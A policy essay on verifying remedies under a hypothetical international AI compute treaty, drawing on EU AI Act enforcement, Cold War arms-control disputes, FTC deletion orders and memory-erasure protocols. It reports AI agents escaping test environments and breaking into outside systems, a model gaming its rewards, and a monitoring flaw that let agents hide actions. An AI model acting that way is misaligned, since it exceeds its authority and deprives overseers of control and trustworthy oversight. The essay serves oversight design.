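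Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 93*. By early December, the Commission had not publicly used it but had sent requests for information, an earlier step in the process. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday. Some requests concerned security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

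The Commission then turned to incidents from the summer, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This makes it hard to negotiate commitments, since a company can't promise to undo something it hasn't noticed.

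In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, but an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said it applies once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.

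Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they ask for every step up to removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about how much computing they use. Without that ability, the Commission could make a commitment on training compute binding but would have to rely on the company's own report of whether it had complied.

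### Why the Krasnoyarsk offer worked

Between states, the other side also has to accept the remedy offered. The Soviet Union made offers over its radar at Krasnoyarsk for years before it made one that the United States would accept.

The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that Soviet leaders chose the inland site because building in the far north would have been harder and more expensive. Soviet leaders claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official, conceded in an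 internal note that it contradicted the treaty (Katayev, 24 December 1986).

Most of the Soviet offers of 1988 would have kept part of the radar. In July, the state news agency announced that Moscow would dismantle equipment but not the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tass Corrects Report on Radar Base Offer to U.S* (1988). A Soviet negotiator privately proposed fitting baffles to limit the beam's angle and letting American inspectors confirm it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Soviet leaders also offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research. Another offer was to dismantle the radar, but only if the United States promised not to leave the treaty for an agreed period.

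In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* of 31 August 1988, the United States demanded that the radar be dismantled and rejected "even a full construction freeze" as insufficient. It also refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Secretary of State George Shultz explaining this position to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze that September. Large radars took years to build, so banning them inland gave each side warning if the other began building a forbidden defence. If the site became a research centre with the radar still in it, it could easily go back to its original use.

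Shultz's advisers Nitze and Timbie turned his reasoning into a test in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. The remedy should eliminate the early-warning capability and restore the time needed to build such a radar to what the negotiators had envisaged in 1972. The two antennas and the buildings under them would have to be removed, but the power supply and some support structures might stay. The test kept the American demand firm without requiring the Soviet Union to destroy everything on the site.

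Both criteria apply to AI. Retraining a forbidden model for medical research would resemble the space centre, since State A might be able to reverse the retraining. The test of rebuilding time gives State B less support for demanding chips. If the agreement always allowed State A to own 10,000 H100s, its negotiators accepted that State A could train the forbidden model in 15 days. Deleting the model would then restore the original position, and State B would have to justify a demand for chips as a way to prevent another breach. If State A had hidden the cluster from monitoring, State B could fairly demand that it surrender the chips or put them under monitoring.

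The Soviet Union halted construction in October 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, but the dispute continued. In September 1989 President Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation on 23 October and compared the station's size to that of an Egyptian pyramid. Dismantling had begun by late May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

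This offer succeeded where the others failed because it removed the capability and asked for nothing in return. The admission also helped, and a senior American official said that such frankness increased confidence. But the United States had asked for dismantling, and Gorbachev had promised it before the public admission. A state that won't admit a breach may therefore still be able to settle a case by giving up what the breach produced. State A would have more trouble proving that it had done so, because deleting a file can't be seen by satellite the way demolishing a 30-storey building can.

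### Why the 9M729 display failed

Russia's offer in 2019 was much weaker. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. On 4 December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance and demanded that Russia verifiably destroy the missiles, their launchers and associated equipment.

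Russia denied any breach. On 23 January 2019 its defence ministry showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launcher and the missile's launch tube at a site near Moscow. A general said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, just inside the legal limit. The United States did not attend and said the display did not prove how far the missile could fly. It announced its withdrawal on 1 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

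The American case rested on flight tests, so displaying a parked launcher couldn't refute it. Anyone could see where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, but a missile's range depends on things such as fuel capacity and weight, which a closed tube conceals. Visitors also couldn't tell whether the missiles already deployed matched the one on display. State A would have the same problem if it invited State B to try out its model. Harmless answers from the model wouldn't reveal how much compute was used to train it, or whether State A kept another version elsewhere.

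Russia's display also only defended its conduct, because it would have left every missile in place. A state that believes it is innocent may reasonably refuse to destroy anything, but it must then offer evidence on the disputed point. That evidence might have been flight-test data and a chance to measure the missile's fuel tank in the case of the 9M729, and it is the logs and checkpoints in the case of State A.

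Better evidence might not have saved the treaty. Gorbachev had a strong reason to remove the obstacle because he wanted an agreement on strategic weapons. On Arms Control Wonk, Krepon guessed that Russia's generals wanted back the missiles Gorbachev had given up, though he called this account of Russian motives speculative. He also argued that President Trump was easily persuaded to leave. If he was right, Russia had little reason to make an offer the United States could accept.

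## Pausing, surrendering or destroying compute

Most of the delay State A has offered comes from idling 9,000 chips for a year. Chips are easier to check than weights because nobody can copy a chip. The parties still have to agree on what State A will do with the chips, which could range from halting one job to shredding them.

### Defining a pause

State A might halt only the suspected run, stop all training at the site, or switch the chips off. A narrower pause disrupts State A's work less but is harder to verify. If State A halts only the suspected run, the same chips can still do other jobs, and the verifier must check that none of those jobs is the halted run under a new name.

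A halt to all training has a similar problem, because data centres also run finished models for users, which is called inference, and the verifier would have to tell the two apart. This is especially hard with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and then learns from the attempts that score well. State A could generate the attempts during the pause, call that inference, and train on them afterwards.

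Switching off every chip removes these ambiguities, but also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong. A sensible order would be to shut down the suspected cluster for a few days while the verifier secures the evidence, then allow inference once inspectors can see what the chips are running.

The agreement should also specify who can end the pause. The web draft from If Anyone Builds It lets the agency approve the restart of an over-limit run but doesn't specify who in the agency decides. Letting such a run continue would amount to an exception to the cap, which under the draft's general rule requires the approval of two thirds of the Executive Council, or ten of its fifteen members. For smaller declared runs, the agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval. Drafters should rule this out for a halted run, or State A could resume the run if the agency missed the deadline.

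Permission to resume training can come with a requirement to restart from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February because the model had begun to game its rewards. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned to do this. State B could likewise insist that State A return to a checkpoint from before the run crossed the cap.

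Under the draft's rule on powering off chips that the agency can't verify, State A could keep inspectors away from the workings of a military cluster, but it couldn't use the cluster in the meantime. The clause gives the agency a lot of power, since it sets no time limit and provides no appeal. A precautionary pause should lapse after a set period, perhaps two weeks, unless the verifier states what it still needs to see.

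### Checking a shutdown from inside the building

If inspectors can enter the site, they can confirm a shutdown without reading any of State A's files. State A first saves its checkpoints and logs. Its electricians then open the circuit breakers for each row of servers, and the inspectors put numbered seals on the breakers. Someone could still restore the power, but they would have to break a seal, which inspectors could detect. Nuclear inspectors have used seals and cameras in this way for decades.

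Electricity meters provide a second check. Nvidia specifies a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, so State A's 10,000 chips would draw almost 13 megawatts before cooling. A single meter at the entrance to the building, with an error of 1 percent of full load, could miss about 100 running chips, while meters on each rack would detect a single running server.

The purpose of the pause determines whether those 100 chips matter. If State A stopped its run on day ten, 100 chips would need about fifteen months to finish it, so a coarse meter is enough for a short halt to training. But a model the size of gpt-oss-120B fits in the memory of one H100. If the pause is meant to stop State A from using the model, the inspectors need a meter or a seal on every server.

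State A can also remove the cables linking the servers and put the cables in a sealed store. Each server could still work alone, but they could not work together on one large run until a crew rewired them. The rewiring would probably take days and would be obvious on camera.

Inspectors need either staff on site or cameras that send images continuously, because the whole cluster could finish the halted run in less than five days. If they only visited weekly, State A could break the seals after one visit and have a complete model before the next. State A can protect its secrets by pointing the cameras only at breakers, doors and cable stores. Verification is harder when inspectors have to estimate power use from outside the fence, which requires different methods and gives larger errors.

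### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused parts of their own work several times in 2026. Nobody had accused them of breaking an agreement on compute, but the pauses are still useful as practice because they show how engineers choose what to stop and when to restart.

After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload before letting it restart. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened security and monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this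 run restarted on 28 August, after the company introduced new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting in September.

OpenAI paused again around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's most advanced models resumed on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Correcting only the original error would have left those flaws in place.

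OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival relying on public statements could have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in force. A treaty would need to require the inspected party to give notice before restarting.

In the summer, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated settings in which a model practises. By 31 August, after several weeks, it had resumed most of this training with a new classifier that detects attempts to escape. Some environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand.

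In April, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems and let none back into training without a new certification. The company admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. They made these mistakes even without an obvious reason to cheat, so the inspected party should not decide alone whether to restart.

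The latest pause is still running. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

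Anthropic has postponed a run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research runs continue during the delay. Because Anthropic's chips are still running, a verifier reading the power meters might see no change.

Neither company has reported that an outsider confirmed any of these pauses or approved a restart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came closest. In a separate pilot earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. BNN Bloomberg reports that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR independently evaluate its models and safety practices, but that is not the same as checking that a particular run has not begun.

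One of OpenAI's internal rules would be worth copying. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This works because stopping one job for an hour disrupts little and because staff have full access to the logs, which a foreign verifier would rarely have.

### Limiting chips without switching them off

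State A may offer to keep its chips running under restrictions. The draft lets the agency limit the speed of chips, their numerical precision, and the rate at which data moves between them. If chips were limited to a tenth of their normal speed, 10,000 H100s would need about five months to repeat the forbidden run, the same as 1,000 chips at full speed. But State A would still have all 10,000 chips, and would only have to remove the limit to regain their full capacity.

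Limits on bandwidth, the rate of data transfer, are meant to permit inference but prevent large training runs. Chips that share a training run must repeatedly exchange updates to the weights, while separate copies of a finished model can answer users without doing so. Suppose State A divides its cluster into 100 groups of 100 chips, and inspectors limit the link out of each group to 1 gigabit a second. Training a model with 100 billion weights produces about 200 gigabytes of updates at each step, which would take 27 minutes to send. If each step covers 16 million tokens, a run of 5e24 FLOP has about 520,000 steps. Sending the updates would take 26 years, compared with 15 days for the arithmetic.

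State A could get around the bandwidth limit by sending updates less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained small models well while exchanging updates only once every 500 steps. If that worked at State A's scale, the transfers would take 19 days instead of 26 years, and State A would finish the run in about five weeks. This helps explain why the draft restricts research into distributed training. The agency would have to lower the bandwidth limit as such methods improve.

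An operating licence would make a pause the default. Each chip would need a signed code allowing it a set number of operations, and would stop when it had used them up. To impose a pause, the verifier would stop issuing codes. The licences would have to be short, because a week's licence would let State A's cluster pass the cap. A day's licence would allow about a third of the cap. State A would mainly object that whoever issues the codes could shut down its data centres in a crisis. A joint body could issue them instead, but its voting rule would then matter as much as the one for inspections.

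In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would combine licences, limits on total FLOP, fixed groups of chips and a global register. They concede that some of these are not ready for use, particularly those that require hardware changes.

| Measure | What exists | What an agreement would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limit | Nvidia's H800, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips | Limits that inspectors can set and check |
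| Speed limit | Software that lets an operator cap a chip's power and clock speed | A version that the operator can't undo |
| Operating licence | Intel has sold licences that unlock extra functions in server processors | AI chips that stop without a valid code |
| Move to a monitored site | Ordinary data centres with guards and cameras | A site under international supervision |
| Chip register | Companies' own inventories | A shared register that inspectors can audit |
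| Destruction certificate | Certificates from firms that shred hard drives | Inspectors from the other side, and an agreed method |

The H800 also suggests that mild limits on chips may not prevent training above the draft's cap. Nvidia built it for China under American export rules, with chip-to-chip links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 3.3e24 FLOP, more than three times the cap.

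### Surrendering chips and keeping track of them

If State B won't accept restrictions on running chips, State A can hand the chips over. The parties first need to establish which chips State A has. The draft requires each party to give the agency a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them.

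Inspectors start with the number of chips on the last register, add deliveries, and subtract recorded transfers and certified destructions. They then compare the result with the number of chips they find on site. If State A started with 10,000 chips, received 200, transferred 50 and destroyed 30, the site should hold 10,120. If the inspectors find 10,070, State A has to explain the missing 50.

For a surrender, the inspectors should read every serial number. For the chips that State A keeps, they can check a random sample. Nuclear inspectors use this approximation for the sample size:

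n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

N is the number of chips on the register, d is the number missing, and β is the acceptable risk that the sample includes none of the missing chips. With 10,000 chips and a 5 percent risk, inspectors would have to check about 300 to detect a loss of 100, and about 1,700 to detect a loss of 16, the most the draft allows anyone to hold without monitoring.

A serial number on a label proves little, since State A could move the label to a dead chip or a dummy. The H100 also contains a unique cryptographic key, which Nvidia included so that customers can confirm the chip is genuine. Inspectors could have the chip sign a random message with this key and then run a short speed test on it. A state with a good laboratory might extract a key, but it would still need a working chip to pass the speed test.

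The chips then need a chain of custody, a record of who held them at every moment until they reach storage. For each handover, the record lists the time, the place, two signatures and the number of the seal on the container. If a seal is broken or an hour is missing from the record, the inspectors count the contents again. Under the draft, State A must give 14 days' notice of a transfer and let the agency observe it. The suspected run takes only 15 days, so State A should power the chips off first and then move them.

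The draft also allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, with notice as soon as practicable and verification afterwards. State A could use this exception to empty a suspected site before inspectors arrive. The agreement should suspend the exception for any site under investigation.

State B will care where the chips go. The draft says that monitored sites should be open to inspection, for example by being within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If the warehouse is in State A, State A could expel the inspectors and take the chips back. A warehouse in a third country is safer for State B, but State A would worry that the host country might use the chips. Storing the chips in one country and their networking equipment in another would slow down anyone who tried to use the chips.

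Surrendering chips exposes fewer secrets than State A might fear, because they keep none of its files once powered off. The disks in the same servers may still hold weights and code, so State A should remove them before shipping and leave them under seal for the deletion work. It should also expect to lose money even if it gets everything back, because chips lose value in storage as faster ones come on the market.

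### Destroying chips and certifying it

Under the draft, the agency must oversee the destruction of any chip and approve the method, and the parties record the result in a destruction certificate. A chip counts as working, even if it is broken or obsolete, until the agency has certified its destruction.

Without this rule, State A could easily steal working chips by reporting them as dead. Chips in large clusters often fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty chips or their memory interrupted a training run 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, State A's cluster would have about 900 such faults a year, although many of the chips would work again after a restart or a repair. If State A hid 500 working chips among these reported failures, those chips would reach the 1e24 cap in about two months. An inspector who visited later could not tell whether a missing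 chip had been scrapped or stolen.

The rule burdens honest operators, who would have to store dead chips securely until an inspector came. Returning a chip to its manufacturer under warranty would count as a transfer and need 14 days' notice. But the rule also gives State A a reason to report failures promptly. If a remedy allows State A to keep 1,000 chips and 50 of them die, it has only 950 working chips until the agency certifies that the 50 dead ones have been destroyed.

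The draft leaves the details of the certificate to an annex that its authors have not written. At a minimum, inspectors would need to follow each chip from the test bench to the shredder:

- They test the chip and read its key immediately beforehand, so that State A can't substitute a dummy.
- They watch it go into the machine, which has to break up the processor and the memory beside it, not just the circuit board.
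- They weigh the debris and keep it under seal until the count is complete.
- Both sides sign a certificate with the serial numbers, date, place and method.

The draft also forbids salvaging or reselling parts without permission, since memory from a scrapped H100 could be used to repair another. A certificate covers only the chips on its list, so if the register is in doubt, State B should be wary of even a large, well-documented destruction.

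Since the loss is permanent, State A will ask why a locked warehouse or a speed limit isn't enough.

### Why New START's conversions left Russia unsatisfied

The United States relied on a similar argument under New START, its 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could have no more than 800 launchers and heavy bombers. A side could remove one from the count by eliminating it (cutting up a bomber, for example) or by converting it so that it could no longer deliver a nuclear weapon.

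The United States converted 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, by removing equipment needed to launch a missile. It also altered 41 B-52H bombers so that they could carry only conventional weapons. In February 2018 it declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit. Russia's foreign ministry replied that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. Russia counted them, along with four disputed silos, and concluded that the United States was about 100 over the limit.

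The treaty let Russian inspectors examine converted weapons, but the two governments disagreed about what the inspectors' observations proved. The United States held that the treaty required a converted launcher to be incapable of firing a missile, but did not require the change to be irreversible. Russia objected that American crews could reinstall the equipment.

Later events gave the objection some support. In July 2025, Congress set aside $62 million to convert Ohio-class tubes to take additional missiles, but barred spending it before March 2026, the month after the treaty expired. The earlier conversions had therefore preserved an option that elimination would have removed. This does not show that the United States broke the treaty, since it kept the tubes out of use while the limit applied.

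Despite the dispute, Russia agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. It suspended its participation only in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and listed the conversions among its complaints. A reversible remedy can therefore be good enough while two states are still cooperating, but it gives the dissatisfied side a grievance to use later.

State A and State B could avoid some of this by agreeing on the standard before any work starts. If a chip only has to be kept below a certain speed, the agreement should say how long the limit must withstand an attempt to remove it. State A could then convert one server and let State B's engineers try to undo the work. State B should demand more than Russia did, because restoring the submarine tubes required an act of Congress that anyone could read. State A might remove a software limit in an evening without anyone outside the building noticing.

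## Deleting a model and proving the deletion

State A also offers to delete the weights, the checkpoints and every model trained on their outputs. No state has deleted a model under a treaty. The nearest precedents are orders from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and has required companies to delete models since 2019.

### What the FTC's orders require

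In most of these cases, a company had gathered or kept people's data unlawfully. The FTC ordered the company to delete its models as well as the data, because a trained model still works after the data is deleted. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) compares the wording of the orders up to January 2025.

| Company | Date of order | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete besides the data |
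|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | November 2019 | Harvesting Facebook users' data to target advertising | Work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data |
| Everalbum | May 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Models developed "in whole or in part" using users' biometric data |
| WW International (Kurbo) | March 2022 | Gathering children's data through a weight-loss app | Almost the same as Everalbum |
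| Ring | June 2023 | Its handling of customers' video recordings | Models developed from reviewing the recordings, unless deletion was "technically infeasible" |
| Edmodo | June 2023 | Breaking the law on children's privacy | Models developed in whole or in part using the data |
| Rite Aid | February 2024 | Face recognition that misidentified customers as criminals | Models derived in whole or in part from customers' photos and videos |
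| X-Mode, Avast | April and June 2024 | Their handling of location data and browsing data | Models developed from the data |
| Mobilewalla, Gravy Analytics | January 2025 | Their handling of location data | Similar to X-Mode |

The FTC has not always required companies to delete their models. In 2023 it let Amazon keep voice-recognition models trained on children's recordings, and only barred the company from using deleted recordings to build or improve models.

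The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, has the most useful detail on timing and proof. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the models, along with numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' consent. For each deletion, it had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted all of the material.

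The order requires no other proof of deletion, such as an engineer's examination of the company's servers. It lasts at least 20 years, during which the FTC can look for signs of a false statement by demanding further reports and records on ten days' notice, interviewing staff who agree to talk, and having its investigators pose as customers. The company may have to pay civil penalties for each violation.

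A 90-day deadline would be far too long because State A could distil the forbidden model into a smaller one in about three days. State A should therefore lock up the weights on the day it agrees to delete them, even if erasing them takes longer.

Negotiators could copy Everalbum's exception for evidence. The company was allowed to keep material that a court or agency required, but it had to list what it kept and name the legal obligation. Once the obligation ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and swear to that deletion too. State A could keep one locked copy for investigators on the same terms. Ring's exception for technically infeasible deletions is more dangerous, because State A could claim that almost any backup qualifies.

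The orders are less clear about a model trained on another model's outputs. The Cambridge Analytica order covers whatever "originated" in part from the data, which probably includes such a model. The Everalbum order covers models developed "using" the data, and a company could argue that a model trained only on synthetic outputs never used it. An AI agreement should name these derived models.

### When deletion is out of proportion

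Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks the FTC's wording could lead to absurd results. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item in the training data would require deleting the whole model. He estimates that Shakespeare's complete works make up about 0.000009 percent of the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If training on them were unlawful, the rule would still require OpenAI to delete GPT-4. Anyone with a small claim could threaten a company's main asset and extract a large settlement, and companies might decide not to build useful models at all.

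FTC officials have compared deletion to disgorgement, a remedy that takes away a wrongdoer's profits. Wilf-Townsend replies that disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrong. He says a court should first estimate how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, as he thinks was probably true of Cambridge Analytica, deletion is usually fair. Otherwise, he says, the court should ask whether the company knew it was breaking the law, and weigh the harm from keeping the model against the loss from destroying it. Courts take a similar approach when a building strays slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the builder made an honest mistake and removal would be very expensive, they often let the building stand and award the neighbour money.

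He also wants courts to consider narrower remedies before ordering deletion. A company could filter the model's answers, train it further, or alter it to remove particular knowledge. The company could also pay a fee whenever the model produces protected material. Wilf-Townsend concedes that these measures work imperfectly and require judges to supervise fast-changing technology, so deletion, which is simpler, may sometimes be preferable.

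Supporters of deletion worry more about remedies that are too weak. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for harvesting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google kept the algorithm that the data had improved. A fine deters only if the regulator sets it high enough, which is difficult when nobody knows what the model is worth. Deletion avoids that calculation and stops any continuing harm. Some supporters see its severity as an advantage because large companies can easily pay fines. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no company had challenged the FTC's authority to order it.

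In the invented case, deleting the main model should satisfy both sides of this debate, because the entire model came from the forbidden run. The two sides would disagree about other models. Suppose State A also has a lawful model with 10 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the forbidden model wrote 10 billion of those tokens, or about 0.07 percent. An order worded like the FTC's could require State A to delete the lawful model, while Wilf-Townsend would probably let State A keep it.

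Commercial value is a poor guide if the agreement exists to prevent a dangerous capability, because a small amount of well-chosen text might teach a model that capability. State B should ask to test the lawful model for the capability, and press for deletion if the model has it or State A refuses the test. If State A exceeded the cap by accident, deleting everything after its last checkpoint below the cap might be enough.

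### Overwriting drives, destroying keys and shredding

Deleting a file in the usual way removes its entry from the drive's index but leaves the contents in place until new data replaces them. The IEEE 2883 standard includes three stronger methods, according to Connolly, a writer for the data-erasure company Blancco. "Clear" overwrites or erases the areas of a drive that a computer can address, which defeats simple recovery tools. "Purge" also protects against laboratory recovery, and "destruct" physically destroys the drive.

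Overwriting is hard to check on the flash drives that AI servers use, because the drive's controller writes new data to fresh blocks rather than over the old ones and keeps spare blocks that the computer can't reach. Parts of the weights may survive there. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable check is to read every physical block, but this is too slow and expensive to be practical.

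If State A has always kept the weights encrypted, it can destroy the key instead. This takes seconds and makes every encrypted copy useless, including backups that State A has forgotten. But the verifier has to establish that no copy of the key remains. A common type of key is only 32 bytes long, so an employee could write it on a slip of paper. Destroying the key is convincing only if the key never left a tamper-resistant device, or if each side held part of it from the start.

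Destroying the key also doesn't erase a model that is already running. Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts data travelling between processors, but according to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights remain unencrypted in the chip's own memory. State A would have to cut the power as well.

Shredding may be the best method for drives that held the forbidden model. State A's 10,000 H100s sit in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. Assuming each server has eight drives and each replacement drive costs $1,000, replacing them all would cost $10 million, about a thirtieth of the price of the chips. Inspectors can follow the drives to the shredder with the same checks they use for chips. State A would lose any lawful data on the drives unless it copied the data first, and inspectors would have to check that the copy contained no model weights.

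### How a secure-erasure proof works

A secure-erasure proof lets State A keep the equipment. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) credits Perito and Tsudik with introducing the software-based version in 2010. The verifier sends the device a fresh random string as large as its memory. The device stores the string and sends it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns the whole string had no room for anything else.

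*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success more exactly. At some step of the procedure, the device's memory must contain a string that the verifier also holds, and that string must be as large as all the device's writable memory. The verifier therefore needs to know the memory's true size. If State A hides an extra drive inside a server, the proof will not detect it, so inspectors have to open the machines.

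Sending a string that large is slow. In 2011, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proposed sending a short random seed from which the device calculates the filling itself. The device fills its memory with blocks called labels, and each label depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

L(n) is the label for position n, H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the earlier positions that the label depends on, and ‖ means joining the data end to end. A device that deleted a label to save space would have to recalculate a long chain of other labels to get it back.

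On an AI server, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors list every memory chip and drive, then disconnect the server from other machines.
2. State A starts the server with a stripped-down operating system that occupies as little memory as possible.
3. The verifier sends the seed, and the server fills its memory and drives with labels.
4. The verifier asks for labels from random positions and allows too little time to recalculate them.
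5. The verifier compares the replies with labels it has calculated itself.

A random sample is enough because State A can't predict which positions the verifier will choose. If State A leaves a fraction f of the storage unfilled, the chance that k random requests all miss the gap is (1 − f)ᵏ. Hiding 2 terabytes among 800 leaves a gap of 0.25 percent, which the verifier would find with 95 percent probability after about 1,200 requests. Finding a gap of 60 gigabytes would take about 40,000 requests, or 40 seconds at a millisecond each.

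The disconnection in step 1 matters because another computer could otherwise store the labels or calculate the answers. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues designed protocols that remain secure when a device has outside help, as long as its connection to the helper is relatively slow (*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, 2024), but AI clusters have very fast connections. Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds and another server's in one or two microseconds (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft). A nearby probe might detect the difference, but unplugging the cables is simpler, and as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated such detection over a data-centre network.

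If the cables stay in place, State A has to wipe everything at once, because otherwise it could move the model to a server that has already passed. Inspectors can test the servers one at a time if they keep them apart and guard them.

### Tests on AI chips

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design on servers with Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. Amodo used a version of the protocols from Bursuc and colleagues. In its basic form, this was very slow. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) required more than 2,000 calculated labels for every one stored, and would have taken 61 hours.

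The engineers shortened this by dividing the memory into pieces and calculating a separate, smaller set of labels for each. If the pieces were too small, a cheater could recalculate a missing label before the deadline. The server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for a reply, so Amodo chose a design in which any label the verifier might request takes at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. Amodo scaled up its measurements to estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the drives.

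Filling the drives is the bottleneck. Amodo tested a 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, but its speed fell sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. The company expects that filling the 15 terabytes of drives in a GB200 system could take more than a day. Writing to several drives in parallel might reduce that time.

Some memory also has to hold the operating system and drivers, so the procedure can't wipe it. Amodo aims to keep this below 1 gibibyte, but small amounts add up across a cluster. State A could cut a 60-gigabyte model into 1,250 pieces of 48 megabytes and hide one on each server. A 2-terabyte model split the same way would need only 1.6 gigabytes per server. After the wipe, inspectors should therefore install a fresh operating system from a file with a known hash, and compare the memory it occupies with what that file should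 produce.

### What the erasure calculation proves

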